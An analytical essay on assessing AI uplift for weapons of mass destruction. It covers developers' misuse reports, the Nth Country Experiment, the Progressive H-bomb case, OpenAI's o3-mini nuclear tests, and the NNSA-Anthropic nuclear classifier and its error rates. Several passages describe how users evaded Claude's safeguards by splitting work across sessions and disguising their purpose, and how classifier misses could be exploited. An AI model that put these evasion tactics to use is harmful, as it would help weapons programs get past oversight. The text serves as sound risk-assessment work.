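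The Yemeni case shows how closely an AI developer can observe an attacker. A cell in the north of the country was working on three weapons programs, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Its members used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers and split the work across sessions to hide its purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. Within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, they returned to ask Claude why it had failed. An intelligence agency might need an informant to learn of the failure that quickly.

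OpenAI has similar access to the working papers of people who misuse its products. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a covert influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to write and polish their internal work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection.

The companies' findings also bear on which attackers an assessor should simulate. In the weapons development cases, Anthropic found that people already had expertise in the hardware and used Claude to write and refine software for it. In cyber operations, it found individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent,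 skill and efforts to avoid detection, 35 for the help the model could give, and 30 for actual or potential impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), so a test that simulated only expert hackers would have left out many of the higher-risk users.

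The same Anthropic publication gives five biology cases, which look more like the work of trained scientists than of novices. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes one proposed project with ties to a military research institute and another user who was compiling an atlas of venom toxins and developing a system for optimizing them. Such work can have peaceful uses. Anthropic could see what the users asked for and what they concealed, but establishing that any of them meant to make a weapon would take other evidence. An agency that already knew the institute, its funding and its other projects could infer more from the same conversations.

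None of this gives an assessor a value for *N*. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable or novel. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. The number of banned accounts also isn't the number of attempted attacks, since one person may open many accounts and most people who ask about weapons may never try to build one.

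The companies also see only part of each operation. One of the Chinese users in Anthropic's cases ran a second model on a private network, and the Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) makes the same point about operators who use different models at different stages of their work. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately may never appear in any company's records.

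The companies have also disagreed about how much attackers gain. In October 2025, after disrupting more than 40 networks, OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not get new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic's more recent account of cyber operations is much less reassuring. The difference may be due to a year of progress in the models, or to the two companies having different users and looking for different things.

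### What public threat assessments leave out

Governments publish some of their judgments, but rarely in a form that fits the formula. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient through 2027, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense. It did not estimate how many more attacks to expect.

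British intelligence assessments express probability on a standard scale, on which "highly likely", for example, means about 80 to 90%. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), an unofficial study, applies this scale to catastrophic terrorism. For the spread of AI capabilities to terrorists through conflicts other than great-power wars, it rates an increase in attempts as "unlikely", a higher success rate as "highly likely", and greater severity as a "realistic possibility".

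Separating the terms like this helps an assessor see that this route would matter mainly through uplift. But the ratings give only the probability that each term will rise, not how far. The statement would be true whether groups' success rose from 2% to 3% or from 2% to 20%, yet those increases would call for very different responses. The secret versions of official assessments may contain better figures, but the WMD Commission's findings suggest that an assessor should not assume so. The commission criticized analysts for failing to state the basis of their most important judgments about al-Qaeda and called for routine ways of quantifying uncertainty.

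### Why developers' thresholds leave intent out

Most developers define their thresholds by what a model can do, without addressing how many people would use it to attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks one developer down for this. Its threshold for biological weapons is that the model "provides expert-level guidance" that makes them easier to develop or more severe. The threshold doesn't include a probability of an attack or a number of deaths.

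The omission has practical reasons. A developer can test its own model, but it can't count the people who want to start an epidemic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are the usual way to measure these dangers because there are no reliable risk estimates for such rare events. Intent also changes faster than a model, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back if a new hostile group forms the following year.

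Caution is another reason to base a threshold on capability alone. A developer that relied on the intelligence agencies' view of private groups in 1994 would have set *N* too low and allowed too much. The agencies' failure to notice Aum would not have affected a threshold based only on capability.

A developer that uses only a capability threshold treats an ability that twenty groups want the same way as one that nobody wants. It also has less reason to decide whom it is defending against, and so whether to test with novices or trained teams. Its choice of safeguards suffers too, because the best safeguards depend on the attacker. If the main danger comes from a few organized groups, investigating accounts and sharing information with governments may do more good than refusing a whole class of scientific questions. Refusals matter more if the danger comes from thousands of scattered individuals.

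Leaving out intent will become a bigger problem as models improve. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the argument that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and that AI could give the skills to people who already have the intent. In Righetti's model, the number of people able to carry out his epidemic scenario rises from about 89,000 to 981,000 when AI helps with both the laboratory work and the planning. A capability test could detect that increase, but the expected number of attacks also depends on how many of the additional 892,000 people would ever try. Righetti had to guess that rate, which he put at a few hundredths per million.

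## Whether nuclear weapons secrets can be worked out from open sources

An attacker without access to secret weapons data may still be able to reconstruct it from published science. If so, a step that looks secret to an assessor is partly public, and an AI model trained on the same publications might help with it. In the 1960s the American government tested whether physicists could do this, and in 1979 it went to court to stop a journalist from publishing what he had worked out.

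### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts were worrying about the "Nth country" that would come next. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out how hard it would be for another country to build nuclear weapons. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory asked what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do with only unclassified technology.

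Most of what outsiders know about the result comes from records released to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University. The laboratory started with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The team had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country could build in small numbers. They could use the open literature and unclassified computing and technical help, but had to avoid classified information. They still needed Q clearances, because their own design would be Restricted Data as soon as it existed.

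The managers also had the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would reveal that they were on the right track.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three, from the spring of 1964 to April 1967, and about three person-years of effort. The team chose to design the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found it a more appealing problem, and wrote that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two critics of the experiment said that a real government might care more about quick results.

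The experiment ended with a "hypothetical test", in which nobody built or exploded anything. Dobson and Selden learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile but small enough for an airplane or a truck. The two physicists considered their design credible without a real test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

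Nobody tested whether the team could have obtained the plutonium, made the parts or assembled a working weapon. The experiment also involved only one team, and an unusually good one. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and put these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Their report has a section on "possible security leak[s]" that they noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature. If those leaks helped, open sources alone would have provided less than the experiment suggests. Outsiders can't check, because the Energy Department has withheld that material and the entire bibliography.

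Even with these doubts, it is the best evidence that secrecy does not prevent capable people from designing a basic nuclear weapon. The physicists could produce a design and defend it with calculations, but they relied on people with access to secret data to tell them how good it was.

### The *Progressive* case

*The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little training in physics, worked out the basic operation of the hydrogen bomb by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb, wrote one of those articles. Morland wrote up his findings for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin.

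On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data, and offered to help rewrite those passages. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, editor Erwin Knoll was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's background could so easily reach what officials were calling perhaps the country's most important secret. The magazine refused to make the changes, and the government sued.

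The judge, Robert Warren, set out both sides' arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The government said the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. It also claimed, more broadly, that it could censor even public information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Hans Bethe, the physicist who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, swore that the public literature did not reveal the concepts Morland described. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find them.

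Warren sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. He did not think the article was a manual, because building a hydrogen bomb, he wrote, takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he worried that the article might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid "blind alleys". Twenty-six years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had the weapon.

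He also found that public information suggested several possible designs, but that no public source correctly described the type the United States used. On this view, much of the danger came from Morland picking the right one. The ruling publicly confirmed that Morland's account was more accurate than anything previously published, which officials would normally refuse to say.

The government dropped the case, and the injunction ended, after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the subject, describes this as the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data because a private party would not comply. No appeals court decided whether the injunction was constitutional, so the claim that the government can censor a combination of public facts still rests on one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

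### How public facts become a secret

The case combined the born-secret doctrine with a second idea, secrecy by compilation, which holds that a collection of public items can be secret if together they reveal something they don't reveal separately. The Energy Department's current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), allow material to be classified this way.

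Alex Wellerstein, a historian whose *Restricted Data* (2021) traces American nuclear secrecy from the Second World War, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (D'Agostino, 2021) that the government once gave him two copies of the same classification guide. Different reviewers had blacked out different words, so he could sometimes read the full text by laying one copy over the other, though he said most of it was boring.

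People can also discover a secret by calculation. Warren mentioned G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The photograph and the physics were both public, but few readers of *Life* could have done the calculation.

Officials have rarely used their power over private discoveries. In the 1960s, the government persuaded four companies to stop private research on uranium enrichment, without going to court. Under a later rule, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide whether to classify privately generated information, and they must do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first used the rule on June 26, 2001, for certain information about separating isotopes with lasers. In its review of Wellerstein's book, the Federation of American Scientists said this power had last been used in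 2001 and called the policy "constitutionally questionable".

Laser separation also shows that nuclear information isn't always born secret in practice. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes a long-standing procedure that let researchers work openly on new ways of separating isotopes until a method showed a reasonable prospect of producing practical quantities of weapons material.

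### Why officials won't say which answers are right

In March 1950 an official from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then controlled nuclear secrets, supervised the burning of 3,000 copies of *Scientific American*. The magazine had printed an article by Bethe about the hydrogen bomb. *Born secret* (2021), a review of Wellerstein's book in *Nature*, notes that the statements that alarmed the government had all been reported before. But Bethe knew the secret work, so readers could have taken anything he repeated as confirmed.

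The Energy Department later turned this concern into a general rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (1997) forbids people with access to Restricted Data from commenting on whether classified information that has become public is technically correct or still secret. A leak does not automatically declassify information. The rules have since been rewritten and renumbered, but they still include a no-comment policy. Training slides from EFCOG, an association of Energy Department contractors, warn staff that a comment can lend credibility to a public claim and so reveal a secret.

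The rule has to cover false claims as well as true ones. If officials denied every false claim and stayed silent about the rest, people could infer that the rest were true. Even yes-or-no answers would soon reveal a secret. If ten values for some quantity have been published and one is correct, someone could find it in at most four questions by repeatedly asking a cleared scientist whether it is in a given half of the remaining values.

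This is a serious problem for a tester without a clearance. Correct answers to some of her questions may already be in print, and she may have worked out others herself, but a cleared colleague can't correct her answer key or even confirm that it is right. Publishing test scores raises the same problem. If a laboratory graded a public model's answers to known questions and published the result for each one, anyone could ask the model the same questions and learn which of its answers were correct. The alternative is to have people who know the answers test the model, as the NNSA did when it began red teaming a Claude model in April 2024, according to Axios.

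Wellerstein told D'Agostino that people with security clearances have little experience of looking for what is publicly known, and are very poor at distinguishing real secrets from classified facts that are on Wikipedia. A cleared laboratory physicist who can tell whether a model's answer is correct might therefore misjudge whether an attacker needed the model to get it. To estimate uplift, an assessor needs both the physicist to check the model's answers and someone to search open sources for what an attacker could find without the model.

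### What AI changes

AI models can speed up the kind of work that Morland, Taylor and the Livermore team did. They can read far more of the literature than a small team could in three years, do calculations, and find contradictions between sources. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that models trained on open papers and manuals may guide less experienced staff through weapons work, and expect the greatest change where models replace tacit knowledge.

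The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports the doubts of Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist and the institute's chief AI scientist. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a filter to stop it revealing them is "moot". Her argument works for secrets that a model could only have copied. It is weaker for those that a capable reader can work out, as Dobson and Selden did without access to them. Allison and Herzog also cite research in which models went beyond repeating their training data and produced new mathematical proofs and chemical reaction mechanisms.

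Finding errors may be the most valuable kind of help, because mistakes have sent able scientists in the wrong direction. During the Second World War, German physicists concluded from faulty measurements that graphite would not work well in a reactor. They turned to heavy water but never had enough of it. American scientists had the correct result and voluntarily kept it out of the journals. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that the German effort might have gone significantly differently if the Americans had published it.

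Real secrets have been used in the same way, to check other work. Klaus Fuchs passed information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and Wellerstein says that Soviet scientists used it partly to coordinate their own research and check their results, rather than simply as a blueprint. An AI model that could reliably identify errors in a weapons program's conclusions would provide some of the same benefit without a spy.

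Models can catch an arithmetic mistake or a violation of known physics by reasoning, but if a step depends on a measurement that nobody has published, they may have to guess. A confident wrong answer could also lead someone to pursue an approach that doesn't work. An assessor has to test whether a particular model corrects more errors than it adds.

### Could a model's output be Restricted Data?

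Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, writing for Princeton CITP, argue that a model that gave instructions for a nuclear weapon "may well be communicating restricted data", even if it had pieced them together from public sources. They base this mainly on the *Progressive* ruling, which other courts do not have to follow. They also mention that the government classified a bomb design that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, produced from public information in 1976.

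If a company releases an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and users can draw nuclear secrets out of them, some or all of the weights might be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they exist. If the company keeps the weights private and filters what users see, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. No court has ruled on either idea.

The law restricts communication more clearly than it restricts discovery. The Atomic Energy Act does not forbid people to generate Restricted Data, but it limits who may receive it. The criminal provision requires intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the government might use AI companies' own warnings about weapons risks to show that the companies had reason to believe this.

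A tester's legal position depends partly on who employs her. The current Code of Federal Regulations leaves decisions about privately generated information to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. It presumes that other new information meeting the definition of Restricted Data is Restricted Data until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides. An employee of the Commerce Department's testing center who gets a detailed weapons answer from a model would apparently fall under that presumption, while a researcher at a private company might wait for a decision that officials have hardly ever made. The rules define a "person" to include individuals, companies and governments but not machines, so responsibility would presumably fall on whoever ran or built the model.

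In either case, she might have to treat the transcript as secret before anyone told her whether it was right. Emailing it to a colleague could be unlawful. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* points out that someone could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it. If she asks the government for a ruling, the answer may hint at whether the design is good, since officials are more likely to classify a good design than nonsense. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the department also had to announce in the Federal Register that it had classified private information.

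A cautious tester might ask only easy questions, or stop whenever an answer becomes specific. That would protect her legally, but it would be a poor test of what the model can reveal, since an attacker would not stop there. Zhang and Henderson want the government to say clearly when a model's knowledge raises these questions and how developers should test for it. They also doubt that restricting information will remain the right tool if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct secrets.

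### Fissile material and engineering

Many historians and weapons scientists would say this gives too much weight to design. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in 1945 that getting the uranium or plutonium had been the hardest task, harder than building the bomb. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the main barrier.

The Livermore team's cost estimates support this. Three young physicists had produced the design, but the team assumed that its imaginary country would need several hundred staff and plutonium plants costing about $60 million in 1960s dollars, plus about $10 million a year to run the plants.

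Wellerstein argues that access to written information rarely explains why states succeeded or failed in getting nuclear weapons, and that politics, cost, treaties, allies, enemies and sabotage explain more. He thinks the best case for secrecy is that it slows a program down and gives diplomats more time. He considers this argument reasonable but hard to prove.

How much time AI would save depends on whether design work delays the program. Suppose a state needs eight years to produce its material and three to design a weapon, and AI cuts the design work to three months. If the state does both at once, AI saves no time. If it starts the design only after it has the material, the total falls from 11 years to eight and a quarter, a saving of 25%.

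The argument is weaker for attackers who already have fissile material or could easily make it. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to produce the material but have not built weapons. For these states, design and engineering could make up much of the remaining work. A terrorist group that stole material would also have passed the hardest step. Selden later said that a bomb was "certainly possible" for such a group if it had real technical skill and plenty of resources.

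AI might also help with the engineering. Allison and Herzog think that models could help a state run a nuclear fuel program and, combined with 3D printing, make parts that export controls stop it from buying. They acknowledge the political scientist Montgomery's more optimistic view that states struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programs, but reply that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who know how to use it. Still, they accept that even extremely capable design tools cannot remove the limits set by physics and the supply of material.

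### Would the world notice?

A state that can make its own fissile material still has to avoid being caught. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are large or give off traces that inspectors and satellites can detect, but the final work on a weapon can be done in small laboratories. Allison and Herzog built a simulation to explore whether AI could help states hide such programs faster than inspectors and intelligence agencies learn to find them.

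They give each side a score. Concealment, *P*, starts at 20 and rises smoothly toward a limit of 120, which represents the constraints of material and physics. Detection, *D*, starts at 50 and rises by 5 points after three years and another 4 after seven, because governments have tended to improve monitoring after crises. The difference, *P* − *D*, determines the chance that a secret program is caught. This chance is nearly 100% at the start, 55% when the scores are equal, and close to a minimum of 10% once concealment is well ahead. They assume that each of the ten capable states has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret program each year, which gives a total of 0.05 attempts a year.

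| Scenario | Early doubling time of *P* | *P* overtakes *D* after | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 23% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 33% |

The results depend almost entirely on when the scores cross. After they cross, nine in ten attempts escape detection, so the expected number is close to 0.05 × 0.9 × the years remaining in the decade. For limited AI, that gives 0.05 × 0.9 × 3.7, or 0.17.

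Allison and Herzog then add a "moonshot" program of three larger improvements in detection, the first after one year. The program cuts the expected number of undetected attempts to 0.003 with limited AI and 0.13 with disruptive AI, but only to 0.39 with transformative AI, because concealment still overtakes detection within a year and a half. If states also try more often when they are unlikely to be caught, the figure for transformative AI rises to 1.44 without the moonshot and 0.90 with it. Allison and Herzog conclude that with very fast AI progress, controls on the technology and efforts to reduce states' desire for weapons would help more than better detection.

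Allison and Herzog present the simulation as a way to structure the problem, and it can't support a forecast. Nobody measured the starting scores. The growth rates come from general trends in technology, such as the 25 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models, and Allison and Herzog assume that the ability to hide a nuclear program grows at a similar pace. The simulation leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but in their formula it reduces the risk by about 6%.

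The simulation also combines weapon design, manufacturing and concealment in a single score, so an assessor can't use it to tell how much a model's knowledge of weapon design matters. But it does give her a reason to consider more than design when the attacker is a state. A model that knew no warhead secrets could still add to the danger by helping a government buy equipment unnoticed or disguise a plant. People who know how intelligence agencies look for such programs are best placed to judge that help.

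## Testing a model for nuclear weapons help, with and without Restricted Data

OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with nuclear secrecy differently. In early 2025, OpenAI tested a model with outside experts and unclassified material, and published the results. Anthropic gave the NNSA access to Claude so that people who work with Restricted Data could test it, and has kept the results private.

### OpenAI's unclassified tests

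AI developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, covers three tests of whether o3-mini, a small reasoning model, could help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

For the first test, a contractor called Scale supplied ten nuclear and radiological experts. After training on OpenAI's risk ratings and a 20-question quiz, they held 123 conversations with a version of o3-mini that had no training to refuse dangerous requests. They looked for ways it could help someone create a weapon, and rated the risk as low in 61 conversations, medium in 54 and high in 8. Further expert reviews lowered all eight high ratings. OpenAI also tried the prompts from those eight conversations on the finished model, which mostly refused, and all its responses were rated low.

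The other two tests were multiple-choice. The first had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to nonproliferation. The second had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculations. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote both sets. The model did about as well as OpenAI's earlier o1 on the first set and about 10% worse on the second.

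OpenAI concluded that the finished model could not "meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear or radiological weapons. But it added that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, "which limits our ability to assess certain steps in the weapons development process". It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

OpenAI did not name those steps, but the limit could affect each test. If the model said something both correct and secret in one of the eight conversations, a reviewer without a clearance might have taken it for a guess and lowered the rating. A reviewer with access to Restricted Data might have recognized it, but the Energy Department's no-comment policy would have forbidden them to say so. The answer keys for the multiple-choice tests were similarly limited to what one author could find out and was free to write down.

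OpenAI's verdict also relied on refusals. Without refusal training, 44% of the conversations kept their original medium rating, and the eight originally rated high dropped to medium or low. Someone who got around the refusals would get help closer to what the ten experts saw.

Secret data would probably not have changed the conclusion about o3-mini for a group with no source of fissile material, because the material is so hard to get that the group is already unlikely to succeed. The untested steps matter more for a state that has the material, and for the much stronger models that came later.

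OpenAI's later documents put more emphasis on other weapons. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treated the company's new reasoning model as highly capable in a domain it called "Biological and Chemical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, still includes nuclear weapons among the risks the company assesses. That doesn't establish how OpenAI tests for them, or whether it still uses the 2025 question sets.

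### The NNSA's red teaming of Claude

The NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. According to Axios, Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. Anthropic dates its formal partnership with the agency from February 2024, about two months before testing began.

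The secure environment matters because the testers' questions and the model's answers can both contain secrets. A specific question may reveal which step a weapons scientist considers difficult, and an answer may be Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it. On Anthropic's ordinary servers, employees without clearances might have received both. In a secure environment, the testers can ask specific questions, follow up on the answers and compare them with classified data.

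Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, and it may know little more than the public about individual answers. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic did not run its own nuclear-risk tests on the model or publish the agency's results.

Even so, Anthropic judged that its current models fell short of CBRN-4, a threshold for substantial help to a moderately resourced state program for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The weapons tests it described in detail were all biological, so readers had no evidence with which to check its judgment about nuclear weapons.

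| | OpenAI's tests of o3-mini | The NNSA's tests of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Ten outside experts, plus two question sets by one author | NNSA staff |
| Secret data | None | Available to the testers |
| Published results | Ratings of 123 conversations, comparisons of test scores | None |
| What the developer learns | Everything the testers found | High-level metrics and guidance |

### How secret knowledge became a classifier

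After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier as a safeguard. The program would sort conversations as a spam filter sorts email, separating worrying ones about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

The NNSA used its red teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, features that distinguish the two kinds of conversation. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a real-time classifier. They did not need to know why the NNSA had included each indicator, and an indicator can be useful without containing the secret that prompted it.

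Testing the classifier was a problem because Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share classified examples. The NNSA supplied some example prompts it could share, and Anthropic used them to generate more. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 of these synthetic prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

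This procedure avoids the problem of secret answer keys described earlier. The NNSA only had to judge whether a prompt was worrying, which it could do without confirming whether any technical statement was true. The agency revealed something about what worries it, but much less than it would have by grading a model's answers to weapons questions.

### What the published figures mean

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It didn't say in its announcement how many prompts were harmful, but the three figures are enough to work it out. If *h* is the harmful share, then

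0.948 × *h* + 1 × (1 − *h*) = 0.962,

which gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. Rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere from 71% to 75%. With 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 benign. The classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

Real traffic has a very different mix of prompts from this test. Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are rare, and most of those are presumably harmless. The overall accuracy of 96.2% is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier performs in use. Even a useless classifier that labeled every prompt harmful would have scored 73% on this test.

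The test produced no false alarms, but it included only 81 benign prompts, too few to comfortably rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 4%. If the true rate were 3.7%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 0.963⁸¹, or about 5%.

If 10 out of 10,000 conversations about nuclear topics were harmful, the classifier would catch 9 or 10 of the harmful ones at the published detection rate. The number of false alarms would depend almost entirely on the false positive rate, which the test did not measure precisely.

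| True false-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful conversations caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 or 10 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 or 10 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 or 10 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 370 | 9 or 10 | 2.5% |

The published test is consistent with all four rows. Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

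Whether 370 false alarms would matter depends on what happens to flagged conversations. If the classifier blocked them automatically, it would cut off hundreds of students, engineers and journalists to stop nine or ten people. If it only sent them for review, a second check could remove most of the errors. A check that cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct flags would leave about 19 false alarms and 9 real cases, few enough for someone to read.

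The detection rate is uncertain too. With 219 harmful prompts, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 91% to 97%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* pointed out that the classifier labeled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign. These misses matter even for a weapons project that needs many conversations, because they are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, a group would get all five of its conversations past the classifier less than once in two million attempts. But a disguise that works once may keep working, and a group can split its work into questions that look harmless separately, as the rocket builders in Yemen did.

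There is another reason to treat the figures as provisional, and Anthropic itself calls the testing preliminary. The company revised the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments on its test results, but did not say in the announcement whether the final figures came from new prompts. If it reused prompts that had guided the revisions, the figures probably overstate how well the classifier would do on new ones.

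### What happened on real traffic

By August 2025, Anthropic had begun running the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experiment. Events in the Middle East had revived public interest in nuclear weapons, and the classifier soon flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these false alarms with a second tool, which it calls hierarchical summarization. The tool reviews several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that the news conversations were harmless.

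The false alarms show the limits of the test set. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic prompts were clearly harmful or clearly benign, while real conversations often fell in between. A sudden news story can also change the mix of conversations faster than anyone can write new test prompts, so a false-positive rate measured in a quiet month may not hold during a crisis.

The classifier also flagged some prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who were running routine tests and did not know it was on. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red teamers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But they had meant the prompts to look dangerous, and a real attacker has reason to make his look innocent.

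Anthropic concluded that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic, but gave no rates. It could estimate what share of the flags were false alarms by reviewing the flagged conversations. Estimating how many harmful conversations the classifier missed would be harder, because Anthropic would have to search many unflagged conversations for a few harmful ones, and its staff might not recognize them without the NNSA's help.

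### Is it "security theater"?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theater. She argues that the classifier is "moot" without secret training data, but she overlooks secrets that a model could derive from other information, and she assumes that the classifier's job is to stop the model from revealing secrets.

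According to Anthropic, the classifier is meant to identify worrying conversations. It could do this even if Claude had no secret information. Someone who asks a model for help with a bomb has revealed an interest in building one, however good the answer is, and a company that notices can investigate the account. If a group is still looking for material or recruiting staff, detecting its request might be more useful than refusing it.

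Khlaaf's criticism is stronger as an objection to what people might infer from the project. A classifier built with a nuclear weapons agency suggests that Claude had something dangerous to reveal and that the danger is now under control. Anthropic has published no evidence for either. The NNSA spent a year on red teaming and then helped build a safeguard, which implies that it thought the risk worth watching, but an agency might do the same as a precaution after finding nothing serious.

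The secret findings could settle part of this dispute. NNSA staff may know whether Claude ever gave a correct answer that was not in the open literature, and whether it corrected mistakes that would have delayed a real program. But publishing individual answers would defeat the no-comment policy. Even a yes or no for each model carries some risk, since a "yes" would encourage people to question that model further.

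Outsiders can reasonably conclude that cleared staff turned some of their knowledge into a form that a private company could use. They can't tell how much of the classifier's performance depended on secrets. Specialists without clearances might have written many of the same indicators, since public knowledge is often enough to distinguish reactor coursework from bomb-building. One way to find out would be to have uncleared specialists write their own list, build a second classifier from it, and test both classifiers on new prompts labeled by the NNSA. If the second classifier did nearly as well, the secrets would have added little. The published figures don't include this comparison.

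### Did other developers follow?

Anthropic hoped others would copy the method. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to implement, but a company that wanted its models tested against Restricted Data would still need the NNSA's time and a secure place to run them.

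Five months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) on nuclear security mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's work, but did not report that any other company had adopted one. The forum had held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025, in partnership with a Vienna research center. The experts said progress was difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. To avoid this problem, the forum decided to study what happens before anyone builds a weapon, mainly the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities.

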